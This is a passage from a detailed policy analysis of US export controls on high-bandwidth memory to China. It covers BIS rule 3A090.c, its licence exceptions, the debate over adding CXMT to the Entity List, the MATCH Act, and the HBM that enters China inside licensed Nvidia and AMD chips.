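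Even the whole stockpile would provide little computing power by Nvidia's standards. On paper, a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, so the 1.3 million 910Cs that the stockpile could supply would equal about 1 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. But the stockpile let Huawei keep producing AI chips through 2025, while CXMT was still preparing to make HBM in volume.

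## The December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) ended most legal sales of HBM stacks to Chinese companies. Most of the roughly 40-page rule deals with chipmaking equipment and the definition of advanced DRAM. The HBM ban is based on one short entry, 3A090.c, which the bureau added to its list of controlled goods. The entry covers every generation of HBM on the market, including stacks made in South Korea, but it doesn't apply to memory that has been packaged with a processor.

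### What entry 3A090.c covers

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. Paragraphs a and b of entry 3A090 already covered powerful AI processors. The December 2024 rule added paragraph c, which covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (GB/s/mm²). This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area, or by the area of the package if the stack has a package of its own. Memory can count as HBM even if it does not follow JEDEC's standards.

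Exporters need a licence to send HBM to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. For export-control purposes, that group includes mainland China and Hong Kong. The requirement also applies to transfers within those places, and to software and technology for HBM. An American company would therefore need a licence to sell HBM to CXMT or to send it instructions for making HBM.

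BIS decides license applications largely by where a company is headquartered. It presumes approval for a foreign company operating in China if neither the company nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. An American chip company's packaging plant in China would qualify. BIS presumes denial for all other applicants, which amounts to a ban for Chinese companies.

Chinese companies cannot avoid the requirement by taking delivery abroad, because HBM for their foreign branches needs a licence too. But a company in Vietnam with no Chinese parent can generally buy HBM without one. It would need a licence to resell the HBM to China, but BIS would have no application showing that the first sale had happened. Exports of AI processors require licences for a much longer list of countries.

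The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, the day BIS filed it for public inspection. The compliance deadline was 31 December, but shipments aboard a carrier on 6 January 2025 could go ahead if the exporter completed them by 3 February. Some of the memory from the year-end rush may therefore have reached China legally in the new year.

### Why BIS restricted memory

BIS already controlled the fastest processors, but a processor needs fast memory to reach its full speed. Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, and BIS wanted to cut off that supply to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production." Its wider concern was that China could use advanced AI for military and intelligence purposes, cyberattacks, and mass surveillance, and that the technology could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction.

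TechInsights later found Korean memory in Huawei's 910C, which supports BIS's claim about imports. But the control could work only as long as Chinese makers could not supply their own HBM, because entry 3A090.c does not stop a Chinese company from selling Chinese-made stacks to Huawei. BIS relied on its controls on technology and equipment to prevent that.

### Which generations exceed the threshold

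BIS stated that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded 2 GB/s/mm². An HBM2 stack measures about 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or 92 mm², and later generations measure roughly 110 to 121 mm². The table combines these approximate areas with each generation's bandwidth, and the results support BIS's statement.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density (GB/s/mm²) | Area at which density would fall to 2 (mm²) |
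|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256–307 | 92 | 2.8–3.3 | 128–154 |
| HBM2E | 410–461 | 110–121 | 3.4–4.2 | 205–230 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110–121 | 6.8–7.4 | 410 |
| HBM3E | about 1,200 | 110–121 | 9.9–10.9 | 600 |

Small measurement errors would not change the result. Even the slowest HBM2 in the table would need to be about 39% larger to drop to the threshold, and an HBM3 stack more than three times its actual size. HBM4 is even further above the threshold because its standard bandwidth is 2,048 GB/s.

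Ordinary memory falls well below the threshold. A GDDR chip with 32 data pins running at 32 gigabits per second delivers 128 GB/s, so it would need a licence only if it were smaller than 64 mm². Typical GDDR packages are about 168 mm², which gives a density of roughly 0.8 GB/s per mm². The threshold therefore separates HBM from the memory in gaming graphics cards without BIS having to name particular products.

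BIS limited bandwidth density rather than bandwidth per stack because a chip designer could have got around a simple per-stack limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Under a limit of 250 GB/s per stack, for example, a maker could have divided an HBM3 design into four small stacks, each with a quarter of the area and bandwidth. Each would deliver about 205 GB/s and pass. Together they would take up about the same space beside the processor as the original stack and supply it just as fast. All four would fail under the density rule, because dividing both bandwidth and area by four leaves their ratio unchanged.

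To get below the density threshold, a maker has to make the stack less useful to buyers by slowing it down or enlarging it. A 121 mm² HBM3 stack would have to run at less than 242 GB/s, about 30% of its normal speed. Spreading the same bandwidth over a much larger area would also work, but then fewer stacks would fit around the processor.

An exporter could lower a stack's calculated density by putting it in an oversized package, because the definition uses the package's area when a stack has its own package. An HBM3 stack would fall below the threshold in a package larger than 410 mm². The buyer would have to remove the stack before using it in an accelerator, and BIS might well treat such a product as evasion.

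### How the rule reaches Korean factories

BIS controls stacks made in South Korea through the foreign direct product rule. The advanced computing version of this rule, in section 734.9(h) of the export regulations, applies to goods in entry 3A090. BIS added HBM to that entry, which extended the rule to foreign-made stacks.

A foreign-made stack comes under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software. It also does if the factory that makes it, or a "major component" of that factory, is the product of such technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) defines "major component" broadly as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. BIS counts equipment as essential if a factory uses it at any stage of production. One etching machine or tester built with the relevant US technology can therefore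 be enough to bring the stack under US jurisdiction.

Suppose Samsung uses such a machine to etch the TSVs in an HBM3 stack. The stack is then subject to US export regulations. Most goods under US jurisdiction can go to most places without a licence, but the stack's bandwidth density is above 2 GB/s/mm², so it falls under 3A090.c and needs a licence to be shipped to China. BIS reviews applications for Chinese buyers with a presumption of denial. Samsung could send an identical stack to a packaging plant in Taiwan for use in an Nvidia accelerator without applying for a licence.

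A memory maker would find it close to impossible to escape the rule by removing every relevant US machine from its factory. BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that, for its new equipment rules, it presumes every integrated circuit has passed through at least one. The same reasoning applies to the DRAM dies in an HBM stack. Samsung and SK Hynix would also risk losing access to the American machines and engineers they need for the rest of their business if they tried.

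The equipment rules exempt many exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. BIS created no such exemption for HBM, so a stack made in Japan gets the same treatment as one made in South Korea.

The South Korean government had played down the damage to Korean companies, and Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. But the new rule also blocked sales to Chinese firms that were not on the Entity List, including any that had been passing memory stacks on to Huawei.

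### License Exception HBM

Many chip companies send components to China for packaging, including for products that are neither powerful nor meant for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security created License Exception HBM so that some of this work could continue without individual licences. Its *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets conditions on the exporter, the memory, the buyer and the packaging site, and an exporter must meet all of them.

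The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in a Country Group A:5 country, and cannot have an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. South Korea is in Group A:5, so all three leading HBM makers qualify.

To qualify for the exception, memory must have a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s/mm². Slower HBM2 qualifies at about 2.8, but the fastest HBM2 in the table is slightly over the limit at about 3.34, and small differences in a stack's measurements could change that result. HBM2E, which Huawei's 910C uses, starts at about 3.4, so neither it nor newer memory qualifies.

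The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and no other US rule may bar it from receiving the goods. Huawei does not qualify because it is on the Entity List. But BIS did not require the designer to come from an allied country, so a Chinese company with a modest networking chip could apparently qualify.

The exporter must ship the memory straight to the packaging site. It cannot use distributors, and it can use an intermediary only if the packaging site has hired that firm to handle freight or customs. These conditions are meant to prevent diversion, since every extra company that handles the stacks could resell them. BIS also ruled out packaging in Macau or a D:5 country at any facility that produces advanced chips, which include processors made at 16/14 nanometres or below.

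The remaining duties depend on where the packaging company has its headquarters, even if the plant is in China. The first column below covers packagers headquartered in the United States or a country in Group A:5 or A:6, provided their ultimate parent is not in Macau or a D:5 country. Taiwan is in Group A:6.

| Duty | US or allied packager | Any other packager |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for the memory | Packager confirms in writing to the chip producer that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the designer | Exporter counts the stacks in the returned chips and compares the total with the number it sent |
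| Route of the finished chips | From packager to designer | Back to the exporter, which sends them on to the designer |
| Limit on the finished chip | Below the 3A090 thresholds, unless a temporary general licence allows more | Below the thresholds for AI processors in 3A090.a and 3A090.b |

A Chinese packager can therefore handle the memory but cannot send the finished chips directly to the customer. An exporter whose count is off by more than 1% must resolve the discrepancy before releasing those chips or shipping more HBM to the same designer or packager. If it cannot, it must report to BIS within 60 days of identifying the discrepancy. The report must include the shipment date, the quantities sent and returned, the companies involved, the packaging site's address, the end use and the steps taken to find the missing memory.

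One per cent is a small margin for packaging. If an exporter sent 10,000 stacks, a gap of 101 would halt further shipments. A packaging line that lost 5% of its stacks in failed assemblies would leave a gap of 500, because the count includes only memory inside finished chips. The exporter would then have to show that the packager had destroyed or returned the failed units. This makes theft harder to hide, but it also makes the exception unattractive for products with poor packaging yields. BIS expected only about ten reports a year.

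A temporary general licence also lets foreign companies assemble, test, inspect and distribute products containing HBM at sites in China. Companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country cannot use it. If the HBM goes into an AI processor that BIS controls, the final user must be outside the restricted countries and cannot be a company from Macau or a D:5 country. If it goes into something BIS does not list under the licence, such as consumer electronics, the product can go anywhere that other rules allow. The licence has no density ceiling, so it can cover HBM3E as well as HBM2.

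### Memory already packaged with a processor

Entry 3A090.c applies to HBM as a separate product. Once a manufacturer packages it with a logic die into a chip whose main function is processing, exporters classify the whole chip by its processor. If the processor is powerful enough to fall under 3A090.a or 3A090.b, those controls apply. If it isn't, the memory does not by itself create a licence requirement under 3A090.

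BIS reasoned that its existing controls on finished chips were sufficient. The approach also means exporters don't have to look for HBM inside every computer or electronic device they ship. Every HBM stack has a base die, which is itself a logic chip, so a seller might have claimed that its memory was already packaged with logic. To prevent this, BIS specified that HBM attached to a logic chip serving as its control interface still counts as HBM.

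The controls on processors use a measure called total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The controls begin at a score of 1,600 for chips that pack their computing power into a small area, and at higher scores for others. A processor that performs 90 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 1,440, less than a tenth of an Nvidia H100's score, so neither of the processor controls, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, covers it.

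The December 2024 rule set no limit on how much HBM such a processor could carry. Eight HBM3E stacks around it would supply about 9.6 TB/s, more than the 8 TB/s of Nvidia's B300. The chip would be too slow at arithmetic to use all that bandwidth in most AI work, but a buyer who wanted the memory could remove the stacks and try to fit them to a better processor. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* describes smugglers pairing Korean HBM with cheap processors to get it into China.

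BIS could respond in two ways to an exporter who tries this. It could argue that the main function of a chip with a weak processor and eight stacks of HBM is memory, which would put the product back under 3A090.c. But the entry has no numerical test for a chip's main function, so an exporter whose chip has a working processor would have some room to disagree. BIS could also act after someone removes the stacks, because they would then be separate HBM again and selling them within China would require a licence. That would give BIS a legal claim against the reseller, but it would first have to learn that a workshop in China had removed the stacks.

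BIS's confidence in its processor controls therefore seems misplaced when the buyer values the memory more than the chip around it. Those controls are based on computing power because they are meant to keep powerful chips out of China. Entry 3A090.c is meant to deny Chinese chipmakers a component they lack, which they could import with a weak processor as well as with a strong one. A limit on a finished chip's total memory bandwidth would address this directly, though it would also catch some legitimate products that combine modest processors with fast memory.

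### Changes since December 2024

The early amendments by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) were mostly technical. BIS (2025) issued clarifications in January 2025 and extended the deadline for public comments on the December rule to 14 March. The following month, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the licence requirements in entry 3A090.

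A larger revision of the AI chip controls followed in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. The restriction does not cover separate HBM stacks, according to the American law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This omission makes sense because a data centre cannot use memory that isn't connected to a processor.

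The same rule requires licences for AI processors going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes many American-owned buyers. BIS chose these countries because buyers there might divert chips to China. However, it put the requirement in a part of the regulations from which the 2024 rule had excluded HBM, so sellers can probably still ship loose HBM stacks to a non-Chinese company in Malaysia without a licence.

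If that company then tried to send Korean-made stacks to China, it would need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Shipping a stack to a third country first therefore does not remove it from US jurisdiction. BIS kept this provision when it formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing that it had never enforced.

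The temporary general licence for HBM expires on 31 December 2026. If BIS lets it lapse, foreign companies that assemble products with newer HBM in China will have to apply for individual licences, because License Exception HBM covers only the slower HBM2. BIS presumes approval for those companies, so they will probably face paperwork and delay.

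## Equipment controls and the dispute over listing CXMT, 2022 to 2026

The ban on HBM sales does not stop Chinese companies from making their own, so BIS relies on chipmaking equipment controls for that. These controls have limited CXMT's purchases since October 2022 but have not blocked them entirely. Some members of Congress want BIS to add CXMT to the Entity List, as it did with Jinhua in 2018, but BIS had not done so by early December 2026.

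### How BIS defines advanced DRAM

According to CSIS, BIS restricts chipmaking tools in two ways. Some machines are useful only for advanced chips, and American companies need a licence to send those anywhere in China. A much larger group of tools works for both old and new chips. American companies can sell these to a Chinese factory unless they know it makes advanced chips, in which case they can sell it almost nothing. What CXMT can buy therefore depends largely on which of its chips BIS counts as advanced.

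The October 2022 definition covered DRAM made at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern. A DRAM chip contains several such patterns with different spacings, so which one to measure was open to dispute.

In December 2024 BIS switched to two measurements of the finished product, which it set out in a slide deck, *Revisions/Additions to: Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024). DRAM counted as advanced if each cell took up less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the memory held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The cell limit was almost the same as the old limit in another form. In the usual DRAM layout, a cell has the area of six squares, each one half-pitch wide:

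6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres

CXMT's newest memory for computers fell just outside both limits. TechInsights measured a cell area of about 0.0020 square micrometres in the company's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip. The die was about 67 square millimetres, which gives a density of 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre. In January 2025, weeks after the December definition took effect, BIS tightened both limits and added a test based on the number of TSVs. A chip that meets any one of the three tests counts as advanced.

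| Test | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch (nanometres) | 18 or less | – | – |
| Cell area (square micrometres) | – | below 0.0019 | below 0.0026 |
| Density (gigabits per square millimetre) | – | above 0.288 | above 0.20 |
| TSVs per die | – | – | more than 3,000 |

The January limits cover CXMT's DDR5. Its oldest DDR4 chips have larger cells and may still fall outside.

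HBM counted as advanced even under the December limits, because BIS calculated density from the capacity of a whole stack. An 8-high HBM2E stack holds 16 GB, or 128 gigabits, on at most about 121 mm², which gives nearly 1.1 gigabits per square millimetre, more than three times the limit. The same method would have classed a lot of ordinary phone memory as advanced, because it also comes with several dies in one package. A 12 GB package would have needed an area of at least 333 mm² to avoid this. The TSV test is better targeted because it can identify an HBM die before it is stacked.

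### What CXMT can still buy

The country-wide restrictions cover extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and the more capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. Government sources told CSIS that the DUV limit starts at the performance of ASML's Twinscan NXT:2000i. Some older immersion machines, which are DUV tools that project light through a film of water to sharpen the image, fall below that limit.

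A chipmaker without EUV can print one layer in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. Each layer then needs more etching, deposition and measurement, so in December 2024 BIS added many tools for those steps to its lists to make multipatterning harder. It also restricted some of the equipment for making TSVs.

For everything else, the rules depend on what the factory makes. After January 2025, an American company that knew it was supplying a CXMT DDR5 line should have needed a licence for nearly everything it sent there. CXMT nonetheless grew to about 300,000 wafers a month and a tenth of the world market. Some of that growth came from equipment it already had, and some from Japanese, Dutch and Chinese tools. The factory rule is also hard to enforce. An etching machine that CXMT orders for DDR4 will work just as well on DDR5 or on the dies for HBM, and the seller may never learn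 where it ended up.

CSIS calls these the strictest controls in the October 2022 package but not necessarily the most effective. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, YMTC and the chip foundry SMIC, among others, had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American exporters. CSIS does not name CXMT among them. In December 2024 BIS published new warning signs for exporters, such as an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips. It also told exporters to treat two connected buildings as one factory if one of them makes advanced chips, unless BIS advises otherwise.

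### What a listing would add

An Entity Listing applies to the company, whatever its factories make, so if CXMT were listed, American suppliers would no longer have to work out which of its buildings makes which chip.

| Sale to CXMT | Present rules | After a listing |
|---|---|---|
| American machine designed for advanced chips | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| General-purpose American machine for a factory making only older DRAM | Usually allowed | Licence needed |
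| American spare parts, software or repairs for that factory | Usually allowed | Licence needed |
| The same goods and services for a factory making advanced DRAM | Licence needed if the supplier knows | Licence needed |
| Dutch or Japanese machine shipped from its home country | Mainly Dutch or Japanese rules | Mostly unchanged |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would probably refuse most of the licences. Losing spare parts and service would hurt CXMT more each year, since it already owns many American machines that need both. CXMT might also be unable to renew American design software it already uses, because BIS specified in December 2024 that a key which unlocks or renews a program falls under the same controls as the program itself.

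The effect would also depend on the kind of listing. According to CSIS, American toolmakers have moved much of their production abroad, partly to keep selling to China within the rules. A machine built in Malaysia with little American content can fall outside an ordinary listing. BIS created a stricter listing to cover such machines, called a footnote 5 designation, and gave it to 16 entities in December 2024. For those companies, US jurisdiction can extend to a foreign-made tool if it contains even one chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern tool does.

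BIS applied the footnote 5 licence requirement only to shipments from outside Country Group A:5, which includes Japan and the Netherlands. So even the stricter footnote 5 listing would not by itself stop ASML from shipping to CXMT from the Netherlands, or Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest chip-equipment maker, from shipping from Japan. A machine with enough American parts could still need a US licence.

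### Why CXMT was not listed

BIS added 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the Entity List in December 2024. It wrote that it listed some of them to impair their production of advanced chips, and others to impair their production of chipmaking tools. It left out CXMT and gave no public reason. CXMT's DDR5 narrowly missed the definition of advanced DRAM at the time, but this does not fully explain the omission, because the company was already preparing to make HBM, which met the definition.

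Diplomacy is a more plausible explanation. The United States wanted Japan and the Netherlands to adopt matching equipment controls, and companies in both countries had a lot to lose if CXMT stopped expanding. But the evidence for this is circumstantial.

The Trump administration has not listed CXMT either. Shepardson (2026), in *Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the administration had held off listing CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others flagged as security risks. By mid-November BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce at the end of October 2025. The timing suggests that the administration stopped adding Chinese companies to protect the truce. If so, CXMT's absence from the list is weak evidence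 of how officials judge the company.

### The Pentagon's list and CXMT's lawsuit

CXMT is on a different American list. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to name Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Being listed can restrict a company's access to government contracts and damage its reputation, but it doesn't stop equipment makers such as Applied Materials from selling the company etching machines.

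The Pentagon added CXMT to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. In February 2026 it published a notice removing the company but withdrew the notice the same day, and in June it confirmed the listing. By then the list had grown from 134 companies to 188, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

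CXMT sued the Pentagon in a federal court in Washington on 28 August 2026. AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reports that the complaint calls the decision arbitrary, unsupported by evidence and a violation of due process. The company says it has no affiliation with the Chinese military and sells its chips for civilian use. It also says it gave the Pentagon information for more than a year, and that the Pentagon never adequately explained why it changed its mind after February.

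The Pentagon based its June decision on CXMT's ties to China's industry ministry and the commission that manages the country's state-owned companies. *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Pentagon's original case relied partly on a claim that CXMT's products were "military grade". CXMT replies that its products follow the ordinary JEDEC standards. This answers the original claim well but does not address the ties to the ministry.

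Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, says the case will test whether such broad ties are enough to make a company military-linked. In *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), a South China Morning Post report, Shi cites rulings involving the sensor maker Hesai, the drone maker DJI and the biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec as signs that judges will examine the government's evidence and sometimes grant temporary relief. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, is also suing over its place on the list.

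Neither outcome of the case would settle whether CXMT can keep buying American equipment. If CXMT wins, BIS could still add it to the Entity List, because the committee that makes those decisions applies a different test that doesn't require showing military ownership. If CXMT loses, American toolmakers could go on supplying it under the present rules. But a ruling for the Pentagon would make it politically harder to explain why the Commerce Department lets a company that the Pentagon calls military buy American equipment.

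### The case for listing

The strongest reason to list CXMT is that it is the most likely source of HBM for Huawei, since it is China's only established mass producer of DRAM. Huawei's 2024 stockpile is nearly gone, so each stack CXMT supplies would undo part of the sales ban's effect.

One argument against a listing is that HBM is a very small part of CXMT's business, and a listing would also hit the memory it makes for phones and laptops. BIS could instead tighten controls on the few tools used only for HBM. This would be less disruptive and would cover the steps where CXMT has the least experience. But it would not limit the supply of dies, which come from the same lines as ordinary DRAM, so supporters of a listing can reasonably answer that there is no way to restrict HBM dies without also restricting ordinary DRAM.

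Listing CXMT would also make the controls easier to enforce. The present rules depend on what a supplier knows about a particular factory, whereas under a listing every supplier would follow the same simple rule. Evasion would still be possible, since Huawei obtained millions of dies from TSMC through another company while it was on the Entity List. A listing would probably be most effective against servicing. A front company can order machines or parts, but it has more trouble disguising a service visit, because the engineer has to go to the machine and can see whose factory it is in.

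Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has added an economic argument. In a letter on 12 November 2026, he urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology. He called the company a growing risk to American "economic prosperity and military superiority", Shepardson reports. The Commerce Department gave a similar reason for listing Jinhua. The danger to American suppliers is remote while memory is scarce and Micron can sell all it makes. Supporters of listing CXMT can reply that factories last for many years, usually longer than a shortage.

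### The case against listing

A listing would cost American toolmakers the most sales at first, because Japanese and Dutch competitors could take over many of their orders. CXMT would then get nearly as much new equipment, while American companies would have less money for research. Supporters of a listing accept that loss and argue that CXMT cannot easily replace every American tool or get a competitor to maintain the ones it has. As at Jinhua, a few gaps in tools or maintenance could matter more than the value of lost sales suggests.

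The world is also short of memory. Sherri Wang (2026), in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*, describes CXMT as trying to turn the shortage into overseas growth. CXMT has about 10% of the DRAM market, so if a listing cut its output by a fifth, the world would lose roughly 2% of its supply. Prices could rise by more than 2% because buyers have few alternatives. But the loss would come gradually as machines wore out and expansion slowed, giving other makers time to respond. Even without American action, CXMT will reduce the supply of ordinary DRAM if it switches lines to HBM.

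China might retaliate. In 2023 it barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure. The day after BIS published the December 2024 package, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. Rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, give it even more leverage. When Congress moved to tighten the rules in July 2026, Beijing called the plans a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

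The usual reply is that a government that gives in to such threats will face more of them, but that does not reduce the risk. The cost of a listing would depend on whether American companies had first found other sources of these materials. A listing that ended the trade truce could cost far more than the toolmakers' lost sales.

ASML objects for a different reason, arguing that a ban would speed up the development of Chinese equipment. When a big customer loses its foreign suppliers, Chinese toolmakers gain its orders and can test their machines with its engineers. Supporters of a listing can point out that China has sought self-sufficiency in chips for decades, and that CXMT was already speeding up its tests of domestic tools in September 2026, with no listing in place. Even so, a listing would give CXMT a stronger reason to accept Chinese machines that are worse than foreign ones, and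 would remain so for some years.

### Allied rules and the MATCH Act

The gap in Japanese and Dutch controls is the hardest problem for supporters of listing CXMT. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, and the Netherlands has required them for its more advanced immersion lithography machines since September 2023. Both countries mainly restrict particular kinds of machine, and neither has adopted a general ban on supplying factories that make advanced DRAM. Ordinary tools, parts and servicing have therefore continued to reach Chinese customers more freely from Japan and the Netherlands than from the United States.

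The United States used the December 2024 exemptions for 33 countries to persuade allies to control the equipment themselves. South Korea had no equivalent controls and got no exemption, so a Korean maker of deposition tools needs a US licence for some sales that a Japanese rival can make under Japanese law. Officials told CSIS that they meant the exclusion partly as an incentive for South Korea to adopt its own controls.

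Congress is considering a more forceful approach, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they refused, the United States could apply its own controls to their equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Digitimes report. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) says the bill targets immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China.

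This could matter more to CXMT than a listing. Without EUV, the company depends on immersion machines to print its finest patterns, and Chinese toolmakers have no established replacement. But the threat to servicing has weakened. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators replaced a proposed ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for US permission. The harm to CXMT would then depend on how often the US government granted permission, and the present administration has been reluctant to act against the company.

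The bill would also cost ASML much more than a listing of CXMT alone. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a version that would have banned servicing outright put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. China accounts for about a fifth of the company's revenue. The Dutch government says it should decide for itself what Dutch companies export, and members of the Dutch parliament have backed it. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, has said that allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation.

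American supporters can answer that consultation has left large gaps for years, while their own toolmakers lose sales to foreign rivals. The United States can also apply pressure because ASML's machines contain American parts. But Washington needs the Dutch to enforce the rules on ASML, and the Japanese and Koreans to help find smuggled memory. Those governments would have less reason to look hard for violations of a rule that was forced on them.

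By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last the plan needed. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the same committee, also supports all three.

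It was still uncertain whether the MATCH Act would pass in 2026. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December. He still expected enough support in Congress for further limits on China's access to chip technology. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against the act.

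## Memory that enters China legally inside Nvidia chips

CSIS notes that buying an AI accelerator also means buying the HBM in it. The sales ban covers only HBM stacks sold separately, so the amount of memory that can legally enter China inside chips depends on which Nvidia and AMD chips the US government licenses. In 2026 the Chinese government has had an even larger effect on that amount by keeping most of the licensed chips out.

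### How much memory each chip carries

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023. Those controls limited computing power but not memory bandwidth. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says Nvidia responded by giving the H20 as much bandwidth as it could. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could lose up to $12 billion in revenue* lists the chip at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a score of 2,368 on the US measure of processing performance, about 15% of an H100's. But its memory delivers 4.0 TB/s, compared with 3.35 TB/s for an H100. Bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text for a single user, so an H20 can do this faster than an H100, which has nearly seven times its computing power.

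The table compares the H20 with the other American chips that have come up for licensing, and with Huawei's 910C.

| Chip | Memory type | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Equivalent in 16 GB stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | HBM3 | 96 | 4.0 | 6 |
| AMD MI308 | HBM3 | 192 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 141 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| AMD MI325X | HBM3E | 256 | 6.0 | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | HBM2E | 128 | 3.2 | 8 |

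The H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20, but only about 1.5 times the memory capacity and 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the difference in computing power at 13 times, but its H200 figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation, and its H20 figure does not.

These capacities add up quickly. One million H20s would carry:

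1,000,000 × 96 GB = 96 million GB = 6,000,000 × 16 GB

A million H20s would contain six million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a little under half of the 13 million that SemiAnalysis estimates Chinese firms bought before the ban. The H20's stacks are also faster, at about 667 GB/s each compared with 400 GB/s for the HBM2E in a 910C, so a million H20s would have about three quarters of the stockpile's total bandwidth.

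### From the H20 to the H200

In spring 2025 the Institute for Progress counted more than 1.3 million Nvidia H20 chips awaiting export to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others, at a total price of over $16 billion. The chips would have held as much memory as 7.8 million 16 GB stacks, more than Samsung reportedly shipped in the last-minute rush of December 2024.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, with a presumption of denial. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H20 follow-up in China won't be based on Hopper, says Jensen* puts Nvidia's loss at $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2026) reports a smaller charge of $4.5 billion in its accounts. The Tom's Hardware article also reports that Nvidia planned to use GDDR7 in its next chip for China, so that chip would have brought in no HBM.

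By then, a lot of memory had already entered China inside Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in late April 2025. At about $12,300 each, the price implied by IFP's figures, those sales amount to roughly 370,000 chips containing 2.2 million stacks of HBM3. All of them came after the ban on loose stacks took effect.

In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed itself and told Nvidia it could resume H20 shipments, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The administration reasoned that if American companies could not sell in China, Huawei would have the market to itself, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm. In August the administration said approved sales by Nvidia and AMD could go ahead if the US government received 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia thought it might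 ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter, but said the government had not yet published a regulation for the payment.

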